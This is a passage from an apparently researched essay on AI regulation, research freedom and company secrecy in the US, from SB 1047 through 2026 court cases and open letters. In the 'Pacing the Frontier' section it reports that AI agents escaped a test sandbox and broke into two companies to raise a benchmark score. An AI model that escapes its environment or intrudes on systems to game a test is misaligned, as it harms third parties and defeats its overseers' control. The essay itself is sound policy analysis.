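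Twenty-one academics and policy specialists wrote to legislators in April 2025 to support the bill. Their letter, published by Fathom (2025), the non-profit behind the bill, praised the plan as voluntary and adaptable. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig all signed, as did Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that such modest bills were winning over opponents of SB 1047. That may be true of some signatories, but Li, Andrew Ng, Stoica and Yann LeCun did not sign. The clearest shift was among SB 1047's supporters, as the four professors who had called that bill the bare minimum now backed a voluntary scheme that offered companies some protection from lawsuits.

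By the summer of 2026 legislators had removed the legal protection and replaced the original scheme with a seven-member state commission on AI standards, with one seat for an academic. The chamber of commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. The criticism was reasonable, and the committee's staff suggested adding working groups of specialists. The committee's list of registered supporters that July included "4 Academics", without names, and the opponents were again business groups.

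In August legislators removed the commission and its standards. BSA welcomed the change but still thought the bill premature. Newsom signed the amended bill in September. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final law requires a state agency to establish, by 2028, how it will select and regulate independent organisations that assess AI risks, but it does not require developers to hire one.

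*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says the bill carries out one of the working group's main recommendations. It does so only partly, because the group wanted outsiders to verify companies' claims, but a company with something to hide can decline the assessment.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register of AI auditors and set minimum standards for their work. Omidyar Network (2026), a foundation created by eBay's founder, supported it. The chamber of commerce and three technology groups replied that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and too few resources for complex audits. They were probably right, but a register with professional standards is one way to build up the profession. The bill was still in a Senate committee on 1 July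 2026, and the final version of SB 813 no longer depended on it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, and the number passed 1,300 within a week. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

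The one-sentence request, which SmarterX reproduces, was for the American government to support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated development, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise.

The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some reports overstated this, including CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which said they had urged the government to slow development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's text, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to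 Pace*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

An accident a few weeks earlier had made the subject urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had then broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the industry might have to pace its work so that society could prepare.

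SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. A "critical safety incident" under the law usually involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, and none of these was reported. The only other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. It is debatable whether the agents had done that.

The companies had begun to change their position before the attack, so the attack does not fully explain the change. By May, OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting audits in Illinois. In June Amodei wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency" and proposed a regulator like the one for aviation, with the power to block the release of models that failed safety tests. SB 1047 had left that decision to the developer, and Anthropic had still asked for substantial changes before it would support the bill.

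Ten times as many people signed in 2026 as in 2024, when 113 AI employees backed SB 1047, but support for regulation had not necessarily grown as much. The 2024 employees supported a particular bill with fines attached, in some cases against their employer's wishes. The 2026 signatories asked for research and diplomacy, and many had their employer's approval. Unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, they did not promise to stop any of their own work.

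### Open models, sceptics and smaller companies

Days before "Pacing the Frontier", a different letter urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The AI Daily Brief wrote that essentially every major technology company had signed it, though Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not. Three days later, Anthropic published its own statement, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But it warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

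A company can consistently sign both letters, since the signatories of one ask for open models to remain legal and those of the other ask for tools that nobody has yet designed. The conflict would come later, with any agreement to slow frontier development. Such an agreement would have to cover developers who release their models' weights, because anyone who has downloaded a model can go on improving it. University researchers who rely on these models therefore still have reason to worry about what a slowdown would involve, even though SB 53 did not restrict them.

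Other researchers doubt that the danger calls for such measures. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the working group's draft, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict development. The working group reported that some experts thought the most serious risks were decades away, while others expected large-scale harm within months.

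The Hugging Face attack weakens the sceptics' case on one point, because AI agents got out of a test environment and did unauthorised damage. The attack is not evidence about biological weapons, and nothing suggests that the agents could not be stopped. Securing test environments better might prevent a repeat without limiting research.

The state laws SB 53 and SB 315 put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which would also pay for the audits. This gives little support to some critics' fear that large companies want regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. The fear is more reasonable when applied to a coordinated slowdown, which would let today's leaders keep their lead, and to limits on distillation, which would take away a cheap way for rivals to catch up.

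### Federal efforts to override state laws

Technology companies also sought federal relief from state AI laws. When the working group reported in June 2025, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on such laws, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted. The next month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the courts.

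TechNet argues for a national rule on the grounds that states are writing different standards, and it cited separate proposals on AI assessment in Ohio and Connecticut. Differing standards could become expensive for companies, although the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar. To reduce conflicting requirements, California's SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, and the state can let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead. SB 53 also overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject. Harvard had wanted Congress to override local rules in this way when Cambridge restricted recombinant DNA.

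A federal law would not necessarily be weaker than state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed organisation twice a year to check their compliance and to judge whether their safety plans are adequate, neither of which California requires.

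### Surveys of AI researchers

People choose whether to sign a letter, so even 1,300 signatures don't show what the field as a whole thinks. Surveys are a better guide, though they depend on who replies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. The survey ran from August to October 2024, while Newsom was deciding on SB 1047 and just after. Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About 56% chose not far enough, nearly the same share as among the general public.

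The academics who opposed SB 1047 therefore probably did not speak for a field hostile to regulation. But the question was about AI in general, and a respondent could have been thinking of deepfakes or biased hiring software, which Li had also wanted legislators to address. Someone who wanted more regulation could still have thought SB 1047 was a bad bill.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted a larger survey, about risk instead of law. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. Roughly 70% thought society should give AI safety research higher priority. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly bad outcome, at 5% on one version of the question, and estimates varied widely. Both surveys predate SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack, and neither covered audits,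 liability or a power to slow development, the measures researchers have disagreed about most.

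## Academic freedom when hazardous AI research happens inside companies

The cryptographers and virologists who appealed to academic freedom mostly worked at universities. Most people who build frontier AI models work for companies that can fire them, choose their projects and own their results. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not protect them from their employers. An AI company that opposes a law by appealing to open inquiry may be claiming a freedom it does not allow its own scientists.

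### What professors claimed in 1915 and 1940

American professors founded the AAUP in January 1915. Within a year it had received eleven complaints, including some about the dismissal of professors and a university president. The AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* divided academic freedom into freedom of research, teaching and speech outside the university. It then set research aside on the grounds that universities already protected it almost everywhere. All five cases the association had investigated concerned, at least in part, what professors had said or done as citizens.

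The committee justified the freedom by its value to the public. Legislators need expert advice, and they can rely on it only if they believe nobody paid the experts to reach a particular conclusion. The committee therefore compared professors to federal judges, whom a president appoints but may not instruct. In return, scholars had to inquire competently and honestly, and other scholars would judge whether they had. The committee claimed this freedom for the profession as a whole, and warned that outsiders would step in if professors failed to discipline incompetent colleagues.

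The committee also described "proprietary" institutions, which exist to promote their founders' opinions. One example was a school that a manufacturer had funded to teach the advantages of a protective tariff. The committee took no position on whether such institutions should exist, but insisted that they must not "sail under false colors" by posing as places of free inquiry.

The AAUP and an association of colleges agreed on the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which entitles teachers to full freedom in research and publication as long as they perform their other duties. Research for money requires an understanding with the university. "Teacher" includes researchers at academic institutions who do no teaching, but not scientists at companies.

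### What the courts added

The AAUP's statements are professional standards that usually bind a university only if it writes them into its contracts or rules. The Supreme Court gave academic freedom some constitutional support during the Cold War. In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), it overturned the contempt conviction of Paul Sweezy, a Marxist economist who had refused to answer the state attorney general's questions about a university lecture. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), it struck down New York rules meant to keep subversives out of public teaching jobs and called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment". The AAUP later added that passage to its notes on the 1940 statement.

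Later courts have disagreed about who holds this freedom. In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), professors at Virginia's public universities challenged a law that required them to get permission to view sexually explicit material on state computers. A federal appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that any constitutional right of academic freedom belonged to the university, not the individual professor. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs, but left open whether this applies to scholarship and teaching.

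### Publishing, experimenting and taking public money

Constitutional protection is strongest for publishing, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a right to carry out an experiment. In a well-known 1977 argument for such a right, made during the recombinant DNA dispute, the legal scholar John Robertson said that scientists cannot publish results they were never allowed to obtain, so the government should not be able to stop research because it dislikes what they might learn. But he accepted that the government could restrict methods that endanger people. His reasoning would allow officials to require containment for a dangerous virus or a secure test environment for an AI agent. It is harder to apply when the danger comes from the result, as with the H5N1 papers.

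The government also has more freedom to set limits when it pays for the work. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar staff in federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The justices added that universities were a special case, in which vague or overly broad funding conditions could be unconstitutional. That year, Stanford successfully challenged on similar grounds an NIH contract for artificial heart research that restricted the release of preliminary results. A university might try the same argument against the 2026 gain-of-function policy, whose terms are vague. But the precedent fits poorly because the policy mainly limits experiments rather than the release of results.

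Restricting AI companies would require a law rather than a grant condition. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered requiring licences to train and release models, and letting the government classify AI research as the Atomic Energy Act lets it classify nuclear research. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they favour such restrictions. They thought licensing would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but classification would be much harder to defend because courts allow the government to forbid publication in advance only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In their view, academic papers would have firm protection, and company research might have somewhat less.

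In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information. AI methods might be even harder to keep secret, because researchers move between companies and many people could test a leaked idea on ordinary computers.

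### What an employer can stop

Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The paper described the risks of ever-larger language models, such as their energy use and the biases in their training data. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

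Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had been submitted for internal review only a day before the deadline and ignored relevant recent work. These criticisms may have been fair, and a journal's referee could have made them, but a referee cannot end an author's employment. Under the AAUP's rules, a university that wanted to dismiss Timnit Gebru for the paper would have had to put its charges in writing and let other scholars hear them. Google had no power over her co-author Emily Bender, who worked at the University of Washington, and the paper appeared in March 2021.

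In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company had placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and had become reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. That December *Wired* reported that OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One of its economists, Tom Cunningham, had left after warning colleagues that his team was coming under pressure to act as an advocacy arm. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources.

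Some secrecy is justified. A company that discovers how its model could help someone make a weapon should not publish the details. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is withholding information for safety or for commercial reasons. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data and methods.

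Employers can also restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report appeared, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. It said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

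### Can a company claim open inquiry?

The AAUP committee's 1915 argument for academic freedom counts against a company that claims that freedom for itself. The committee wanted professors protected because the public needed advice that their employers could not shape. A company can shape its scientists' conclusions, or at least decide which ones to release. It has also accepted none of the duties that come with academic freedom, such as letting other scholars judge its researchers' work. By the committee's standard, a company laboratory is a proprietary institution. It may do excellent research, but it misrepresents itself if it keeps its methods secret and then opposes regulation as a threat to free inquiry.

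Defenders can reply that knowledge is just as useful to the public when a company's employee finds it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Matt Blaze worked for AT&T when he found the flaw in the government's Clipper system. First Amendment law supports this reply well, because courts protect the right to receive information as well as to express it. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on that right to argue that Americans may encounter ideas from any source, including a machine.

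The public value of knowledge is a strong reason to stop the government from censoring papers written in company laboratories, but a much weaker reason to exempt companies from safety rules for their experiments and products. It is also a reason for companies not to suppress their own findings, since the public has an interest in the papers Google DeepMind held back as well as those it released. Within companies, the best claim to academic freedom therefore belongs to researchers who want to publish work against their employer's wishes.

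### Are model weights speech?

When a company releases a model's weights, it both publishes a scientific result and distributes a working system. The question of how the law should treat such releases became more urgent in July 2026, when the American and Chinese governments both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

Civil-liberties groups and academics had already argued that the First Amendment might protect model weights. In a 2024 comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, they told the government that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue, and cited the rulings that source code is speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict publishing open models. Scientists do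 use weights to communicate in one sense, because other researchers often need them to check a claim about a model's inner workings.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that the code rulings do not generally extend to model weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from looking at a model's billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. Most people who download weights want to run them.

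Rozenshtein borrowed an example from Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who had criticised the ruling in *Junger*. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. Otherwise, the First Amendment would cover nearly every object and action, since almost anything conveys information about itself.

Rozenshtein distinguished weights from scientific data such as a seismograph's output, because people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, whereas they use a seismograph's output as a description of the world. He accepted two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, though most people use models through a company's website and never need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone released weights as a protest against regulation, but the government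 could still win under the draft-card test, under which Philip Karn had lost.

Mark and Scher similarly thought the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train models, because engineers read and discuss them, but not the resulting weights. They overstated their case by writing that the Ninth Circuit had declined to protect object code, the machine-readable form that weights most resemble. The court's panel in *Bernstein* left that question open.

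Other lawyers base their arguments on the text that models produce. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they decide which posts to show. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, drew on that decision to argue that courts should apply the toughest constitutional test to such regulations. Barthold likewise treats a company's choice of training data and guardrails as editorial. This argument could be a good defence against a law dictating which political opinions a model expresses, but it applies poorly to a rule requiring companies to protect weights from theft or test whether a model helps people make weapons.

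Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights in general. Courts might still be more sympathetic to a doctoral student who publishes a small model with a thesis than to a company that releases one of the world's most powerful models, because the student is plainly trying to communicate a result and the government would have a much weaker safety argument.

### Disclosure laws and the right to stay silent

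The main lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 concerned laws that make companies reveal information. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The summary covers the data's sources and approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or machine-generated material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue. That weakens the claim that nobody can comply without giving away valuable secrets.

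In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might reasonably ask whether a model had been trained on medical data. But Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence.

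The appeal depends largely on how strict a test the judges apply.

| Test | What California must show | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling reason, and no less restrictive way to achieve it | xAI wants this test |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Bernal applied this test |
| Rational basis | The law requires plain facts, for a legitimate purpose and without undue burden | California wants this test |

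If the appeal judges applied strict scrutiny and ruled broadly for xAI, they could endanger the reporting duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with California in a July 2026 brief. It argued for a relaxed test because companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work, according to the institute's summary of the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

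Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges seemed doubtful of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November 2026. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law would force it to change the answers of its model, Grok, to suit the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined the case with a separate claim that the law itself required discrimination (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), so the courts may never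 decide whether xAI was right.

xAI went to court in California to avoid publishing, unlike Bernstein, who sued so that he could publish his work. The company may have a sound legal claim to keep its trade secrets, but academic freedom cannot support that claim, because professors justified their freedom by what they would tell the public.

### University researchers who depend on company models

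Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, a problem Fei-Fei Li raised during the dispute over SB 1047, so their researchers often have to study models that companies own. A company can change or withdraw a model in the middle of a study. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept access open for them.

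Companies can also change their models without announcing it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed more than its ability. Researchers could not settle the question by examining the two versions, because OpenAI had not released either.

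In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models launched only days earlier (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for every customer (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). An American graduate student using Fable 5 for a thesis would have lost access too.

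The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so outsiders could not easily judge its reasons. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggested that Anthropic might have a defence, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available. That exemption would be easier to claim for a model that anyone can download than for one that runs only on a company's servers.

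thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought lawyers needed better arguments than "code is speech". Ball wanted test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression, and asked who outside the companies could bring them. A university researcher who had lost a project overnight might be a good candidate, though courts often defer to the government on national security.

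### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

Employees may learn of a danger long before anyone outside the company does. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept anonymous reports and to let employees go public if no adequate channel existed.

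SB 53 gave some of these employees legal protection in California. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people at the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

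SB 53's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other researchers. It applies to reports made to officials or within the company and does not include a right to publish. Gebru's paper would not have qualified, because bias and energy use fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The law therefore helps employees who have found an urgent danger but does little for those who want to pursue research their company doesn't welcome.

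Outside evaluators can publish what employees cannot, but they usually need the company's cooperation to test a model before release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for GPT-4. A company can also decide which evaluators to invite, what they may see and whether they may publish. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require developers to involve any.

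Researchers who test a released model without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 academics and other specialists signed a letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to suspend or sue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. They had some reason to fear lawsuits, since X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, had sued two non-profits that collected posts to study hate speech. A trial judge dismissed the case, and appeal judges doubted X's attempt to revive it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Even a weak lawsuit can take up years of a small research group's work and leave it with legal fees.

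A safe harbour would stop companies from punishing researchers, but it would not give researchers any new access. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for social media by letting approved researchers demand certain data from the largest platforms. A similar right for frontier AI would allow university scientists to study models even if the companies disliked their questions. It would also carry more risk, because someone could steal the weights from any additional laboratory that had access to them. Supervised access on the company's own computers would reduce that risk, and the research could remain independent provided the company could not choose the researchers or veto what they published.

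## Why some research communities prevailed and others did not

Between 1977 and 2026, governments proposed or imposed at least eight major restrictions on hazardous research or the models and software it produced.

| Dispute | Restriction | Researchers opposed | Dissenters in the field | Main allies | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1977–78 | Federal licensing of laboratories | More than two dozen scientific societies, including ASM | George Wald, Jonathan King | Universities | Congress | No bill passed |
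| Cryptography papers, 1977–82 | Government review before publication | Martin Hellman, George Davida | Colleagues who accepted voluntary review | Newspapers, scientific journals | NSA, Congress | Voluntary review only |
| Encryption software, to 2000 | Export licences | Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn | Dorothy Denning, who wanted to preserve wiretaps | Software companies, civil-liberties groups | White House | Most controls lifted |
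| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Removal of details | Ron Fouchier and other flu researchers | Michael Osterholm, David Relman | Experts at a WHO meeting | US officials, advised by NSABB | Published in full |
| Virus funding pause, 2014–17 | No new money for some experiments | Scientists for Science | Marc Lipsitch, Relman | No large outside group | White House | Three-year pause, then case-by-case review |
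| DGOF ban, 2025–26 | No federal money | ASM and dozens of other organisations | Simon Wain-Hobson, Alina Chan | Medical colleges, patient groups | President Trump, NIH | Ban adopted |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties and liability for AI developers | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Ion Stoica | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Google, Meta, investors | Governor Newsom | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Hardly any | – | Business groups, which opposed it without them | Governor Newsom | Signed |

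Researchers got most of what they wanted in five of these disputes. They hardly contested SB 53. Both of their defeats concerned federal funding for pathogen research.

### Prestige

Officials need facts they cannot check for themselves. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, described how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dealt with constant attacks on its science. In the early 1980s the agency claimed that formaldehyde posed no significant human cancer risk, but the claim collapsed because the agency's panel seemed to favour industry. Industry scientists later produced new evidence that low doses were less dangerous than earlier rat studies had suggested. EPA staff doubted the evidence, and this time they had outside experts review it. The dispute ended after the experts called the work an important first step that needed more checking.

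In 1977, biologists used their expertise to fight a Senate DNA bill. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that Harlyn Halvorson of ASM argued that four years of experiments had made bacteria either no more dangerous or less dangerous. Few senators could have checked this. That autumn Edward Kennedy withdrew support from the bill, which was his own, and The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited the scientists' campaign. Expertise counted for much less in 2025, when NIH's deputy director reportedly listed tuberculosis studies for suspension after the agency's own reviewers had judged them safe.

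Politicians also like to share responsibility for a decision. In 1989 the EPA's head asked its Science Advisory Board to rank environmental dangers. The board's 45 experts warned that such rankings would always depend partly on subjective values, but Jasanoff found that people widely treated the result as a scientific judgement, mainly because an independent body had made it. When Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that both chambers had passed, he could similarly point to his work on safeguards with Li, one of the country's best-known computer scientists.

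By May 2024, when Democrats joined Republicans in criticising Peter Daszak, virologists could no longer offer politicians this protection. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin, a co-author of "Proximal Origin", and Baruch Fischhoff, a risk specialist, defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun*. Wain-Hobson (2026) replied in *Headwinds and harm* by asking for one example of a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous part of the research had helped to develop. The government did not change its policy.

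Seats on advisory committees give researchers influence before a dispute becomes public. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, or control over a kind of work, and that understanding one profession's success requires looking at its rivals. A profession may have full control of its work or only a subordinate part in it. His theory helps explain why scientists who accepted the NIH safety rules fought so hard over who would apply them. Kennedy's bill would have given non-biologists six of the eleven seats on a national commission, and a third of the seats on each local committee would have gone to non-biologists with no connection to the institution. Halvorson objected that this delegated too much authority to lay people.

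Biologists had dominated NIH's first Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which wrote the rules that Congress was debating. They seem to have valued the committee even after it broadened its membership. When an NIH director tried to abolish it in 1996, the American Society for Microbiology was among the objectors, according to the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. In 2026, by contrast, virologists did not get a guaranteed seat on the board that will review doubtful experiments.

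The work of these committees is seldom purely technical. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff argues that advisers help draw the line between science and policy as they give advice. NSABB's members did this in 2012, when their vote on the H5N1 papers depended partly on how other governments would react if the United States withheld the findings, a subject on which microbiologists have no special authority.

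Researchers can also warn that talent or business will go elsewhere. The warning worked for encryption because foreign companies were already selling hundreds of rival products. Harvard used a domestic version in the 1970s, when one of its officials told Chira that uniform national rules would save scientists from choosing a university by its local regulations. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall warned that students would abandon virology during the 2014 pause, but the pause lasted three years. The threat carries less weight when officials think the work is dangerous, since some of them may want it to leave.

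### Academic freedom

As a legal claim, academic freedom has helped researchers mainly when the government tried to control what they published. Bernstein and Peter Junger persuaded appeal judges that source code is speech, although neither won a final ruling against the export controls. Biologists in 1977 got less help from the claim that the First Amendment also protects experiments, which even the NIH director had given up.

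Academic freedom has been more useful for recruiting allies. In June 1977 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1977) warned California's two senators that regulating recombinant DNA research would endanger scientific freedom. The societies that joined Halvorson included one for laboratory animal science, and probably few of its members did recombinant DNA research. Some of these allies also had a practical motive. Fields reports that scientists feared the bill's technical definition could extend regulation to other genetic research.

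Defending the principle in public did not always protect colleagues who disagreed. An opinion article in The Harvard Crimson accused the biologists of sacrificing other scientists' freedom of speech to keep their own freedom to experiment. It quoted Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology at Harvard, who had dropped out of the controversy because she and others felt "very pressured". Wald also described professors who agreed with him but kept quiet.

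Appeals to academic freedom are weaker when the government funds the research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that academic leaders had long suspected that taking government money would mean giving up their academic freedom. They lost this fear after the Second World War, because other scientists judged the grant proposals and officials seldom interfered. Their earlier suspicion had some basis, since in 2025 the Trump administration suspended grants that peer reviewers had already approved.

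The argument is even weaker for a company, which can stop its own scientists from publishing. The academics who opposed SB 1047 therefore based their case mostly on the needs of universities, although the bill's duties would have fallen on companies. Newsom did not use their argument in his veto message.

### Merit, money, courts and unity

The merit of the researchers' case explains only some of the results. Later evidence supports the biologists of 1977 and, for the most part, the cryptographers, and both groups won. But the tuberculosis researchers lost despite having a strong case, and so did some others. Huxiu reports that NIH also halted antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Merit alone also cannot explain the veto of SB 1047, since Li's prediction of a "death knell" for academic AI was a large exaggeration.

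Hindsight also makes the winners look wiser than they were. Fredrickson thought that anyone judging the Asilomar conference should ignore the fact that none of the feared hazards appeared in the next 15 years, because nobody there could have known that they wouldn't. The legislators who dropped the recombinant DNA bills only three years after the conference should be judged the same way.

Industry money could explain the encryption rules of 2000 and the veto of SB 1047, but not the cryptographers' defence of their papers in the late 1970s or the publication of the H5N1 studies, because no large industry campaigned for either. Recombinant DNA is harder to classify. Wald told Chira that some pioneers of the technique sat on the boards of companies that hoped to use it, and Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* noted that General Electric already held patents and two universities had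 applied for them. Still, universities and scientific societies did most of the visible lobbying.

SB 53 is the clearest counterexample. Newsom signed it even though all its registered opponents were business groups. However, Anthropic supported the bill, and it lacked the duties that companies had disliked most in SB 1047, so it was a weak test of industry's power.

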